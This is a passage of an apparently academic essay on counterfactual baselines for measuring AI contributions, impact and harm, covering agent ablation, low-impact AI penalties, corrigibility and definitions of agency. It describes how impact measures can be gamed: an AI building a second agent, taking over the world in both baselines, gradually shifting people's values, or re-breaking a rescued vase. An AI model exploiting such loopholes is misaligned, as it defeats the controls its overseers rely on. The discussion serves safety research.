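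An auditor who only tried deleting agents would recommend keeping the team as it is, while one who tried replacing them would recommend changing three of its models. The two results are not strictly comparable, because the researchers ranked the agents separately for each intervention, so the three they deleted may not be the three they replaced. The ethics test also had only 200 questions, so four points is about eight answers.

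Prompt optimisation gives better evidence that the intervention should match the decision. When an engineer can improve only one agent's instructions, an earlier method picks the agent whose removal does the most damage. This gave an average success rate of 44.2% across the tasks and team structures. Picking the agent whose improved instructions help the most gave 48.0%, even with the simple leave-one-out calculation.

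### Removing an agent or changing a message

All four interventions apply to a whole agent, and ablation is a poor guide to the value of a single message from that agent. *The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) considers teams in which one agent writes a plan and another uses it to solve a mathematical problem. Deleting the planner replaces its plan with an empty message. If the planner would never have sent an empty message, the solver receives an input it would never have received in normal work, and its response to that input becomes part of the planner's measured value.

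In such a team, the distance between the distributions of the solver's inputs with and without the planner is at least 1 − p, where p is the probability that the planner would have sent an empty message anyway. (The distance is 0 if the two distributions are the same and 1 if they never overlap.) Repeating the experiment doesn't reduce this distance, so however many times it is run, ablation measures the value of having a planner at all, not the value of a particular plan.

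They instead go back to just before the planner wrote its message, substitute another message that the same planner might have written, and let the team finish. They do this several times for each substitute message and compare the average results. With four runs per message, the ranking of the messages had a correlation of 0.69 with a ranking based on 16 runs. The correlation was only 0.29 for a model trained to predict the messages' value without rerunning anything, so here too, running the supposed world worked much better than estimating it.

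Ablation corresponds to McDonnell's excision standard and substitution to the change standard, so the near-copies that worried Lewis can also cause problems for substitution. If every plan the planner might write is equally good, substitution gives each one a value of zero, even if the team would do badly without a plan.

Rewinding works only if the record contains everything that affects what happens next. Chen and colleagues express this by saying that the trace is the state. Their teams meet this condition because the agents read only recorded text. Chen and colleagues offer no guarantee if something outside the record matters, such as a part of the world that text can't restore.

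### Outside the laboratory

Society falls far short of that condition. Nobody can restore a country to the day before a chatbot came out and let events run again. The team experiments also have no equivalent of the invented firm's staff cuts or old code. The agents don't lose skills over the years or retrain for another job, and no company reorganises itself around them. The finding that an orchestrator accounts for 34 points of a team's success is almost no help in predicting what would happen to an economy that lost its AI systems, because people would have time to react.

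Italy's four-week suspension of ChatGPT provided a rough substitute for an experiment. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) compared open-source developers in Italy with those in France and Portugal, 88,022 people in all. Productivity, measured by counting new projects, saved changes to code and proposals to merge changes, fell by 6.4% in Italy relative to the other two countries. Output dropped by about 15% among the least experienced quarter of developers, while the rest showed no significant change. An earlier study by Kreitmeir and Raschky, which compared only the four days before the ban with the four days after it began, found no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of output.

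The ban resembles stopping the running copies at the invented firm. Italian developers lost access to ChatGPT, but the ban didn't remove the code they had already written with it or undo what they had learned or forgotten while using it. Like Anna's comparison, the 6.4% therefore estimates the loss from a sudden, short interruption for people who are already used to the tool.

Replacement matters here too, since developers could have switched to GitHub Copilot, a rival coding tool. To check, Bonabi and colleagues compared projects by whether Copilot fully supported their programming language. Productivity fell by about 5% where it did and 8.5% where it did not. Some switching would produce a difference in this direction, but the difference is well within the margin of error, and they conclude that there was no substantial switching. They got similar results for the first week of the ban alone,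 before many people were likely to have found a way around it.

A randomised experiment would avoid some of these doubts, but METR's second study of programmers had problems beyond refusals to take part. Participants submitted tasks, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI for each. Between 30 and 50% of them said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. For newly recruited developers, the estimated effect of AI was a 4% cut in time per task, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase. This estimate covers only the tasks people were willing to risk doing without AI.

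### Supposing that nobody reacts

Another approach is to leave people's reactions out of the supposed world on purpose and to say so. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) is an early and unusually explicit example. It asks how the software that places advertisements on Microsoft's search engine, Bing, would have performed if one scoring model had replaced another "without incurring user or advertiser reactions". Users who see too many irrelevant advertisements learn to ignore them or leave, and advertisers change their bids when their results change. The question holds both kinds of behaviour fixed.

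Bottou and colleagues defend imagining this world against the objection that it is impossible because nobody could change the model without provoking some reaction. They reply that nobody changed the model in the first place either, and that a counterfactual may contain more than one false condition. That seems logically right, but it doesn't settle whether the counterfactual is useful, because a company that really changes its model will also get the reactions. Bottou and colleagues accept this and recommend watching for signs of trouble in measures such as human ratings of how relevant the advertisements are, since a company can easily raise its revenue for a while at its users' expense.

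Leaving out reactions makes the question much easier to answer from data. In one experiment, the researchers multiplied the score that an advertisement needed for a prominent position by a random number m, drawn afresh for each page, and recorded 22 million pages over five weeks. To estimate the average number of clicks per page under a different threshold, they gave more weight to pages whose random number would have been more likely under it:

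Y* ≈ (1/n) Σ yᵢ p*(mᵢ) / p(mᵢ).

Here yᵢ is the number of clicks on page i, p is the probability density from which the experimenters drew m, and p* is the density in the supposed world. The experimenters checked the method on a separate group of pages with thresholds about 18% lower, and the estimates matched the measurements closely. They assigned individual pages, not people, to the groups, so no user saw a consistently different Bing. This suits a question about a world without reactions.

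The method can't go far beyond what the system has already done. About 95% of the random multipliers lay between 0.52 and 1.74, and the uncertainty grew sharply outside the range the experiment explored. The method can compare one scoring rule with a similar one, but a Bing with no scoring model would produce pages that hardly appear in the data, so there would be little data to reweight.

Later in the paper, Bottou and colleagues let the advertisers react after all. If the company changes a setting θ by a tiny amount dθ, the change in a result Y is

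dY = (∂Y/∂θ + Σ Ξₐ ∂Y/∂bₐ) dθ,

where bₐ is advertiser a's bid and Ξₐ is how strongly that bid responds to the setting. The first term is the effect with every bid held fixed, and the sum adds what the advertisers' responses contribute. The invented firm allows the same calculation. The assistant's reviews change the number of bugs by −60, and the firm's response, six fewer reviewers at −10 bugs each, changes it by +60. The two cancel, which is why stopping the copies and rehiring the reviewers left the total at 130.

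The equation works for Bing only if advertisers choose their bids rationally and bid often enough for the company to estimate what a click is worth to them. It leaves out advertisers who might have started bidding after the change. It also applies only to changes so small that the market stays close to its current balance, so it doesn't cover the removal of an entire AI system.

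## Is it enough to suppose that the system was never switched on?

Switching a system off is the easiest removal to specify, because it takes only one two-valued variable. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, built a safety proposal on it. They wanted a powerful AI to be safe even if its goal was badly chosen. An AI meant to filter spam might shut down the internet, and one meant to cure a patient's cancer might kill the patient along with the cancer cells. They proposed penalising such an AI for making the world very different from how it would have been if nobody had managed to turn it on, rather than listing everything it must not do.

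In their set-up, the start signal travels along a wire that passes through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. X is the event that the signal arrives and turns the AI on, and ¬X is the event that it doesn't. The AI maximises

U = u − μR,

where u is a score for the task, with an upper limit, R measures how much the world given X differs from the world given ¬X, and μ determines how heavily this difference counts.

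The gas plays the same role as Lewis's small miracle but breaks no laws of nature. It removes one run of the AI and leaves the weights, the developers and their plans as they were. The baseline is therefore like Anna's world, in which the centre has bought the endoscopy software but it is switched off. This baseline is suitable because the penalty is meant to restrain what the AI does once it starts, and the AI cannot undo its own development.

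### The penalty in a small world

R can't compare the two worlds atom by atom, because the atoms will differ whatever the AI does. Some large differences shouldn't count either. If an election is so close that one voter's breakfast decides it, an AI that serves apricots instead of biscuits may change the result, but Armstrong and Levinstein don't consider this a high impact. They therefore compare what one could predict beforehand. They sort possible worlds into cells according to chosen variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. If V_w stands for the values of these variables in world w, one version of the penalty is

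R = max_w |P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | ¬X)|,

which is the largest change in the probability of any cell.

An invented case has two variables, whether the Shanghai stock market closes up or down and whether air pressure in Dhaka is high or low. Without the AI, each of the four combinations has a probability of 0.25. A modest plan for filtering spam scores u = 0.9 and changes no probability by more than 0.01. An ambitious plan scores u = 1 but involves buying so many companies that the Shanghai market becomes 90% likely to close up. Two combinations then rise to 0.45 and two fall to 0.05, so R is 0.2.

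| μ | Do nothing | Modest plan | Ambitious plan | The AI's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.899 | 0.98 | Ambitious plan |
| 10 | 0 | 0.8 | −1 | Modest plan |
| 100 | 0 | −0.1 | −19 | Nothing |

One could start with a very large μ and lower it until the AI does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the first useful setting may already be dangerous. In this example, the modest plan comes out best for any μ between about 0.5 and 90, but nobody would know the range for a real AI in advance. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the fixed weight on a similar penalty with a weight that adjusts as the agent works, and gives formal guarantees about how often violations occur. This helps with setting μ but doesn't address which world to compare against.

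The formula for R also has a flaw, because adding variables that the AI doesn't affect can shrink the penalty. Armstrong and Levinstein want millions or billions of variables, so that the AI can't gain power without disturbing some of them. But if we add ten variables to the example that behave like independent coin tosses and that the AI doesn't affect, each cell splits into 1,024 smaller ones, and the penalty for the ambitious plan falls from 0.2 to about 0.0002. Adding up the changes in all the cells, rather than taking the largest, would avoid this, and the paper allows for softer versions of the formula.

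Choosing the variables also sets a boundary around the system. The variables can include the whole county's electricity consumption, if the AI's share is too small to detect among normal fluctuations, but not the AI's own consumption, which differs between X and ¬X whatever the AI decides to do.

### Learning that the signal failed

Armstrong and Levinstein use ordinary conditional probability for simplicity, although they note that a counterfactual might sometimes be preferable. The two methods give the same result if nothing but the gas can stop the signal and the gas has no connection with anything else that matters.

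But other things can cut a wire. Suppose the gas blocks one start in a million, while an earthquake destroys both the wire and the surrounding city at one start in 100,000. Then

P(earthquake | ¬X) ≈ 0.91, but P(earthquake | do(¬X)) = 0.00001.

The conditional baseline is a world in which the city probably lies in ruins. An AI that left the city standing would incur a large penalty, which it could reduce by knocking the city down. The designers built the AI to be used, so they want X to be almost certain, and this makes the problem worse. The less often the gas interrupts the signal, the more likely a failed start has some other explanation. Conditioning on the narrower event that the *gas* blocked the signal solves this particular problem.

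### What the repairs decide

If the signal failed, the developers would still have the AI and would probably try again. The baseline would then contain the same AI, started a few minutes later. If the AI took over the world in both cases, the two worlds might look much the same, and the penalty for the takeover would be small. Armstrong and Levinstein mention this in a footnote and suggest that the AI could be designed to disregard later attempts to turn it on. This change removes every run of the AI from the baseline instead of only the first. It also requires an assumption about what the developers would do instead, such as give up or build a different AI.

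Another difficulty is that people react to the AI's existence. News that it had done anything at all might influence economic policy, philosophy and the development of later AI. Suppose that in the invented example, news of either plan disturbs the Shanghai market so much that R is 0.2 for both. The ambitious plan then scores higher than the modest one at every value of μ, so adjusting μ can't make the AI choose the modest plan.

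Armstrong and Levinstein therefore put the AI in a sealed box. Boxes are usually meant to keep an AI from affecting the world, but this one keeps outsiders from seeing whether the AI is on. They will assume that it is, since X was almost certain. The baseline is then a world in which everyone believes the AI is running, although it isn't. If investors put large sums into the company or frightened citizens protest, they do so in both worlds, so the penalty doesn't include these reactions. Only the AI's decisions count as its impact. That may be reasonable for restraining the AI, but it would be a strange way to assess what the company has done to society.

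A useful AI also has to send messages, and a coherent message from the box would reveal that the AI was on. The first solution is to install a random source that produces a message whenever the AI is off, and to compare only worlds with the same message O:

R = max_w |P(V_w | X, O) − P(V_w | ¬X, O)|.

A source that picks among 27 characters at random has about one chance in 10¹⁴³ of producing a given 100-character message. The formula still works, because a conditional probability doesn't depend on how rare its condition is. But if the message persuades a government to start a war, it does so in both worlds, and the war adds nothing to R. Armstrong and Levinstein accept this. They aim here to block every other route by which the AI could influence the world, and they say that the message itself can still be very dangerous.

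The alternative is that when the AI is off, the box contains something else that can write sensibly, such as a person, a weaker AI or a chatbot. A coherent message is then unremarkable, but the AI can minimise its penalty by imitating the stand-in perfectly, which makes turning it on pointless. To get useful work from the AI, Armstrong and Levinstein compare worlds in which the advice turned out well. Suppose the AI recommends one of a thousand stocks, and a random selector picks one if the AI is off. If the chosen stock outperforms all the others, the owners announce that the advice was good. Without the AI, this announcement has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. The AI may make it far more likely, but the resulting world must resemble one that a lucky guess would have produced.

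These repairs variously replace the AI with silence, gibberish, a chatbot and a lucky guess. A stock tip that makes the AI's owners rich has a large impact compared with silence, but almost none compared with a lucky guess.

### How long the absence lasts

The noisy wire removes the AI for its entire run. Researchers who study side effects, such as a robot breaking a vase on its way across a room, have also tried much shorter absences. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compared three baselines in small simulated worlds:

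- **Starting state:** how things were when the agent began.
- **Inaction:** how things would be now if the agent had done nothing since it began.
- **Stepwise inaction:** how things would be now if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action.

They treat doing nothing for one step as equivalent to being turned off for that step.

Using the starting state as the baseline doesn't suppose that anything is absent, and it causes trouble when anything besides the agent can change the world. In one simulation, a sushi dish moves along a belt towards a hungry customer. Under two of the three measures of change that Krakovna and colleagues tested, the starting-state baseline led the agent to take the dish off the belt so that nobody could eat it. Neither inaction baseline led the agent to do this, because the customer eats the sushi if the agent does nothing.

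The two inaction baselines give different results when a vase is about to fall off the end of a belt and the agent gets 50 points for removing it. Under the inaction baseline, the rescued vase is compared with what would have happened if the agent had never acted. The vase would have broken, so the penalty continues for as long as it stays intact. Under several versions of the penalty, the agent collected its points and then put the vase back on the belt to break. With stepwise inaction, the penalty stops once the vase is safe, because the vase will stay safe if the agent now does nothing. The agent then left the vase off the belt under every measure tested.

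In *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, Krakovna (posting as Vika, 2020) describes a case where stepwise inaction does worse than the inaction baseline. A self-driving car accelerates towards its destination and will keep a constant speed unless it acts. A pedestrian is crossing ahead at a red light. If the car had never acted, it would still be at its starting point and the pedestrian would be unharmed, so the inaction baseline gives it a reason to stop. Under stepwise inaction, the moving car drives on by default, so hitting the pedestrian incurs no new penalty, while braking might.

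A standard remedy for delayed effects is to simulate, at each step, what would follow if the agent did nothing from then on, both with and without its latest action. The car is then penalized for the predicted collision when it accelerates. But the penalty applies whether or not the car later stops, so it still gives the car no incentive to stop.

An agent should sometimes reverse its own earlier actions, as when the car brakes, but it shouldn't break a vase it has rescued. Vika suggests going back to the longer absence and changing the task reward so that the agent earns points for as long as the vase is intact, rather than once for lifting it. This would remove the incentive to break the vase, but it relies on a well-designed task reward.

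Even when a system is supposed absent only briefly, something has to take its place. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a car on a winding road will crash if its driver does nothing. Spilling coffee in the car then adds no penalty, because the coffee would have spilled in the crash anyway. A better baseline would have the car follow the road, in effect replacing the driver with a less ambitious one, but they say this is hard to define in a way that works for every task.

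An agent may also build a second agent. According to *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, this completely undermines every impact measure that uses the stepwise baseline, including the one with Armstrong and Levinstein's billions of variables. This is probably because the second agent keeps working while the first pauses, so the baseline already includes whatever the second agent does. If the baseline instead supposes that the first agent never acted, the second agent doesn't exist in it. With that baseline and a measure that doesn't refer to the agent itself, the first agent gains nothing by building a second.

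Stepwise inaction is still in use. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts this baseline because the baseline penalises each action only once and never penalises inaction.

### A coin that freezes the AI for a minute

Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, ran into the problem of duration while trying to define corrigibility, which is roughly an AI's readiness to let the people in charge correct it. Harms's formula multiplied how much the AI empowers those people by how closely their values match the values they would have if the AI followed a "null policy" of doing nothing. The second factor was meant to discourage manipulation.

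A reader asked what the null policy would imply about the rest of the world, and so about how people's values would develop. The implications are awkward over several years. Harms had already noted that people with an inert AI would probably deactivate it and build another. If the new AI went on to brainwash them, the original AI could match the baseline by brainwashing them in the same way. The reader added that the AI couldn't protect people from manipulation by others either, because the manipulation would have succeeded if the AI had done nothing.

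Harms replied by proposing a much shorter absence. Suppose that every minute, a quantum coin gives the AI one chance in 10³⁰ of taking no action, and the AI otherwise behaves normally. The baseline is then what people would value if the AI had frozen for just that minute. People wouldn't scrap an AI for freezing for one minute, so the baseline doesn't include a replacement. The AI can also build people a fortress against manipulators if they want one, since the fortress stays standing while the AI is frozen.

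The coin works like the noisy wire, but applies to each minute rather than the entire run. Like stepwise inaction, the coin may overlook harm that accumulates slowly. Suppose an AI changes someone's values so gradually that each minute of conversation reduces their similarity to the baseline by one part in a million. The score for each minute is 0.999999, which looks harmless. If the reductions compounded over a year of uninterrupted conversation, the similarity would fall to about 0.59.

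Harms thought the formula inadequate from the start and later discarded it because of another supposed world in it. To measure empowerment, the formula subtracted how well things would go if people acted on randomly chosen values instead of their own. An AI could therefore raise its score by making that supposed world terrible, and Harms concluded that the AI might ruin the real world in the process.

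### Doing nothing and not being there

All these proposals treat an agent that does nothing as if it were absent, but the two can differ. A hospital with a silent alarm system may be worse off than one with no alarm system, because its nurses expect the alarm to sound. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, allow for this. Their model has a table of probabilities for what happens after each action the agent can take, and a separate table, P_∅, for what happens if nobody deploys the agent. The baseline value is

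V_∅ = E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ₊₁)],

where the states s follow P_∅, r is how good each state is for the designer, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later states count for less. The comparison starts from the state of the world when the agent becomes available, so everything people achieved before then remains in the baseline.

An agent is detrimental if it does worse than the baseline value, but it need not be catastrophic, since it may only have knocked over a vase. Marklund and colleagues therefore add a second reference point, called orthogonal value, which is the value of a very simple course of events unrelated to what people want, such as a world whose state is drawn at random at every step. If the baseline value is 100 and the orthogonal value is 0, an AI that leaves the world at 97 has undone 3% of the benefits of human activity and other favourable conditions, while one that leaves it at 20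 has undone 80%.

P_∅ also has to include any AI that a rival would have deployed instead. The definition takes the table as given, so whoever fills it in decides what to include.

### Harm compared with what?

On the most widely accepted philosophical account, an action harms someone if that person would have been better off without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turn this into a formula for use by AI systems. The expected harm of an action a, compared with a default action ā, is

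h = E[max{0, U(ā) − U(a)}],

where U is how well the person fares. The formula compares two outcomes for the same person, and because it counts only losses, one patient's recovery can't cancel another's death.

Their example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. The survival rates are equal, but half of the patients treatment 2 kills would have recovered on their own. Compared with no treatment, treatment 2 therefore has an expected harm of 0.1, and treatment 1 has none.

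These figures depend on taking "no treatment" as the default. An appendix to *Counterfactual harm* compares a doctor whose guidelines require treatment 1 with a bystander who has no duty of care. In both cases, the patient is given nothing and dies. The natural default is treatment 1 for the doctor and no treatment for the bystander. The expected harm of doing nothing is then 0.3 for the doctor, because treatment 1 would save an extra 30% of patients, and zero for the bystander. Similarly, a diagnostic program that overlooks a tumour does harm compared with a clinic where a doctor would have found it, but not compared with one where nobody would have looked.

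The default matters just as much when the agent is an AI. Richens and colleagues imagine an assistant that manages Alice's $80 investment, which has an average return of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. Their default is to leave the investment alone, which is also what would happen if she had no assistant. If the default were instead to cancel the investment and give her back the $80, an assistant that left it alone would count as harming her whenever the return was below $80, which happens about 42% of the time.

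Richens and colleagues argue that no single default suits every case and that having to state one is an advantage. The same is true of medical trials, where a treatment is effective only compared with a placebo or another treatment. The argument is convincing, but it means the formula can't settle a dispute between people who favour different defaults.

Agreeing on a default doesn't always settle whether someone was harmed. Suppose a thief takes $1 from a man whom a second thief would otherwise have robbed of $2. The man is a dollar better off than if the first thief had left him alone, yet most people would say that the first thief harmed him. Now suppose someone shoots a man to spare him from otherwise certain death by torture. Many people would say that the shooting did not harm him, although the two cases have the same causal model. Richens and colleagues conclude that harm, like the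 contraceptive pill's effect on thrombosis, can be measured in total, including what the act prevented, or along the direct route alone. An AI company that defends its product by saying that a competitor would have released something worse is relying on the total measure.

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) uses a default level of well-being instead of a default action. Roughly, an action harms someone if it causes them to end up below that level when an alternative would have left them better off. This avoids choosing a default action but still requires choosing a level. In one of the paper's examples, whether Veronica harms Betty by rescuing her depends on the level chosen.

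Richens and colleagues object that this definition also counts some harmless decisions as harmful. Suppose an officer decides not to rescue a drowning soldier, and an enemy sharpshooter kills the soldier. If the officer had attempted a rescue, a second sharpshooter would have killed the soldier. The definition permits a comparison in which the officer attempts the rescue but the second sharpshooter still holds fire, as he actually did. The soldier survives in that comparison, so the officer counts as having harmed him, even though the officer could not have saved him.

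A more recent definition has no single default. For any two actions where one is better on average, *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the harm rate of the better action as the share of people who fare worse under it than under the other. Compared with no treatment, Treatment 2 is better on average but has a harm rate of 10%. The definition doesn't compare the two treatments, because their averages are equal. It also doesn't cover a world without the AI, unless that world is equivalent to one of the AI's available actions.

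When money depends on the comparison, the person who chooses the default has a reason to choose a convenient one. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which proposes a way to price the risks of AI agents' actions, therefore fixes the null action in a contract, so the operator can't change it after seeing the charge. The contract also specifies which parts of the outside world count, such as financial ledgers, databases, messages to third parties and legal commitments. There is no charge for the agent's internal reasoning or for merely generating text. If the agent gradually makes the operator's staff worse at their jobs, that has a price only if the contract lists their skills.

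## Do definitions of optimisation and agency need a world without the agent?

Measures of impact and harm assume that someone has already identified the agent. Definitions of optimisation and agency are meant to establish beforehand whether anything is steering events, and how strongly. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, proposed a measure of that strength that also depends on a hypothetical world.

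The measure requires a list of possible outcomes, ranked from worst to best. One counts the outcomes at least as good as the actual one, divides by the total and converts the fraction into bits, with one bit for each halving. The second-best of eight outcomes is worth 2 bits, because two outcomes in eight, or a quarter, are at least that good. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, an online essay from 2023, replaces the count with a default distribution, meaning the probabilities of the outcomes if the optimiser does nothing or isn't there. The optimisation power of an outcome x is then

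OP(x) = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as x),

where P is the default probability.

One reader of the essay explained why counting outcomes isn't enough. Suppose the list includes a huge number of outcomes in which the laws of physics break, all ranked below the one in which they hold. Judged by counting, even a stone would be an extremely powerful optimiser, simply because the laws held. A default distribution avoids this by giving the outcomes with broken laws almost no probability.

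### The robot and its owner

Another participant in the discussion imagined a robot that tidies a room. The room can be tidy or untidy, and without the robot it would be tidy with probability 1/2048. When the robot tidies it, that counts as −log₂(1/2048) = 11 bits of optimisation.

Now suppose that if the robot weren't there, its owner would tidy the room half the time. The default probability of a tidy room is then 1/2, and the robot scores 1 bit for doing the same work.

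Yudkowsky originally described the score as the improbability of the result if there were no optimisation processes around. The owner is also an optimiser, so this baseline removes both the owner and the robot, and the robot's score returns to 11 bits.

| Supposed world | Chance of a tidy room | Robot's score |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody tidies on purpose | 1/2048 | 11 bits |
| The robot is gone and the owner tidies half the time | 1/2 | 1 bit |
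| A rival robot takes its place and fails once in 2,048 attempts | 2047/2048 | 0.0007 bits |

Yudkowsky noticed that people change the baseline in a similar way when they judge machines, comparing a solution with what a person would find obvious rather than with random noise. He gave this as one reason for the common complaint that AI had made no progress. He also pointed out that programmers built the chess computer Deep Blue in a single effort, but the program had to search for good moves again in every game. Supposing that the program never existed therefore credits its programmers with all its wins at once, whereas supposing only that it missed one game credits the program with that game.

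The score also can't fall below zero, which makes it a poor measure of harm. If the owner would have tidied the room half the time, a robot that always wrecks it scores 0 bits, while leaving the room to the owner scores half a bit on average. A commenter on the essay suggested measuring the improvement over the default in standard deviations instead. If a tidy room is worth 1 and an untidy one 0, the tidying robot then scores +1 and the wrecking robot −1 against the same owner. This version gives harm a negative score, but it needs the same default distribution.

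### "The entire problem"

One participant objected to the measure with an example of two buttons, one that produces the best possible world and one that produces a taco. The buttons are equally easy to press, yet the measure assigns far more optimisation power to one than to the other. A default distribution could account for difficulty, since a taco is more likely to turn up in Berkeley than in a desert. But the participant thought that finding the right default distribution was "the entire problem", because anyone who knows how likely the taco is by default has already worked out most of what makes it hard to get. The participant expected a correct default to exist, but thought it would depend partly on the world and partly on what the observer knows.

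Earlier in the discussion, someone else had objected that learning how an optimiser works makes its results less surprising, so nothing would be an optimiser to a person who knew everything. The reply was that Yudkowsky meant the measure to be relative to a prior, the probabilities someone holds before seeing the evidence. The relevant prior is for a world with no optimiser. Studying the robot's circuits may make the tidy room unsurprising, but it doesn't change how likely the room was to be tidy without the robot. Becoming more certain that the room would have stayed untidy even raises the robot's score.

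That answers the complaint about knowledge but not the objection about the default distribution, because 1/2048 and 1/2 are both reasonable priors for a world without the robot. They differ only in their assumptions about the owner.

A participant who defended the robot example proposed an experiment to replace the imagined worlds. The experimenter would set up a messy room and record what happens with the robot in it, then set up the same room again and record what happens without the robot. This would replace beliefs with frequencies, but the experimenter would still have to decide whether to let the owner into the room, and measuring how often a tidy room occurs would take thousands of trials if it occurs only once in 2,048.

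A high score doesn't establish that an optimiser is present, either. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post imagined a situation in which any optimiser would achieve at least 100 bits. A result worth 10 bits would then be evidence *against* an optimiser, even though a result that good would happen by chance only once in 1,024 times. Deciding whether something is an optimiser therefore also requires knowing what would happen if it were one.

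### Systems that recover from disturbance

Alex Flint's 2020 definition of an optimising system doesn't require removing anything. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) summarises the definition this way: a part of the universe is an optimising system if it reliably moves towards one of a few target states. The test is to disturb the system and see whether it still gets there. If someone scatters socks in a robot's room, the robot picks them up, so the room and the robot together form an optimising system. A ball in a valley also qualifies, because it rolls to the bottom even if someone nudges it on the way.

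Kenton and colleagues call the proposal insightful but say it leaves open which part of an optimising system is the agent and which is its environment. Flint suggested looking at how easily one can redirect the system towards a different target. Kenton and colleagues doubt that this would identify the agent's decisions, since changing almost anything in a system changes its likely outcomes. New instructions would make the robot pile the socks on the bed, but glue on the floor would also change where the socks end up.

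One could look for the agent by removing things from the room until it no longer gets tidy, but this test again depends on supposing things absent and has the same difficulties. If the owner steps in whenever the robot is missing, the room gets tidy without the robot, just as the window broke without Suzy when Billy had a rock ready. Removing the power supply does stop the tidying, but nobody would call the power supply the agent. In *Defining optimization*, the research group Dovetail lists finding a formal definition of optimisation among its core research problems.

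### Agents as systems that would adapt

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its policy (its rule for choosing actions) if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent, because it would choose a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

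The rock might score many bits of optimisation power when compared with a world without it, because removing it lets the water flow and few rocks would fit the pipe so well by chance. This definition also involves changing the pipe, which shows that the good fit was an accident.

To make the test precise, Kenton and colleagues add a second layer of variables to the causal model. Each ordinary variable gets a mechanism variable, which specifies how the ordinary one depends on its causes. Their example is a mouse in the middle of three squares, which can choose to go left or right. There is ice on the ground, so the mouse moves in the direction it chose with a probability of 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 0.9 and on the left with a probability of 0.1. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with a probability of

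0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7,

and if it chooses left, with a probability of 0.3.

The mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese are ordinary variables. The slipperiness of the ice, the usual place of the cheese and the mouse's rule for choosing belong to the mechanisms. If an experimenter starts putting the cheese on the left nine times in ten, left becomes the better choice, and a mouse that has learned about the change will switch to it. It will also switch if the cheese stays on the right but the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the side it didn't choose.

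The mouse must be able to learn about the change, for example over many trials. If the experimenter secretly moves the cheese once, after the mouse has settled into a habit, the mouse's failure to adapt doesn't show whether it is an agent.

Adapting isn't quite enough, because one mechanism might respond to another for reasons that have nothing to do with its effects. Kenton and colleagues therefore also cut the links between variables:

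- **Cut the choice off from its effects.** If the floor carries the mouse to a random square whatever it chooses, the mouse no longer has a reason to respond when the cheese moves. The mouse's choice had been adapting for the sake of its consequences, so the procedure labels it a decision.
- **Cut the position off from the cheese.** If the mouse is equally likely to get cheese on either side, it stops caring how slippery the ice is. Its position mattered only as a means to the cheese, so the procedure labels the cheese, and not the position, as the goal.

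The moving floor is as close as this method comes to a world without the agent. It removes the influence of the mouse's choice but keeps the mouse. Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure correctly identifies decisions and goals under several assumptions. One is that every agent always makes the best available choice, which isn't true of real mice or AI systems.

### How the choice of variables brings the boundary back

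The procedure begins with a list of variables chosen by a modeller. Kenton and colleagues use a thermometer to show that different lists can lead to different decisions and goals without any modeller making a mistake. One modeller includes the blueprint, the finished thermometer and whether its reading is correct. The blueprint is then classed as a decision and the correct reading as its goal, because the designer would have drawn a different blueprint for a different temperature scale. A second modeller leaves out the blueprint, and the thermometer becomes the decision. A third leaves out whether the reading is correct, and the thermometer becomes the goal.

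The number of agents can also depend on the choice of variables. In a common design for learning systems, an "actor" chooses actions using a "critic" that predicts their rewards. There are two agents, each with its own goal, if both components have variables, but only one if the variables are coarser. "Without the agent" could then mean deleting only the critic or the whole system.

The problem is harder when a person and a machine share a goal. Kenton and colleagues apply their procedure to a robot that helps a human get what the human wants, and it wrongly assigns all the decisions to a single agent. They hope to fix this in later work. Until then, the method can't separate an AI assistant from its user when the assistant is perfectly helpful, even though people would like to know what such an assistant contributed.

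The boundary also extends in time. If someone converts a heater into a cooler, the thermostat still works as before and makes a cold room colder, so it isn't an agent on this definition. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, which means that the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Kenton and colleagues take the same view of most systems trained by reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards. The trained policy won't adapt to a different environment because it is frozen, but the training process would have produced a different policy there. Removing the agent would then mean going back to before the training.

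Language models don't fit this pattern neatly. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2023) note that they can learn some things from a prompt. A model with frozen weights might therefore still change its behaviour if a user told it that two buttons had swapped functions. Whether a running copy counts as an agent in its own right depends on which changes it can learn about while it runs.

### Scrambling what a system knows

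Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, leave the system in place and remove only the match between it and its surroundings. They want to know how much of a system's information about its environment helps it to go on existing. If x is the state of the system and y the state of the environment, they replace the actual starting probabilities with

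p(x, y) → p(x) p(y).

Each state of the system and of the environment stays as common as before, but the system's state no longer carries any information about the environment's state.

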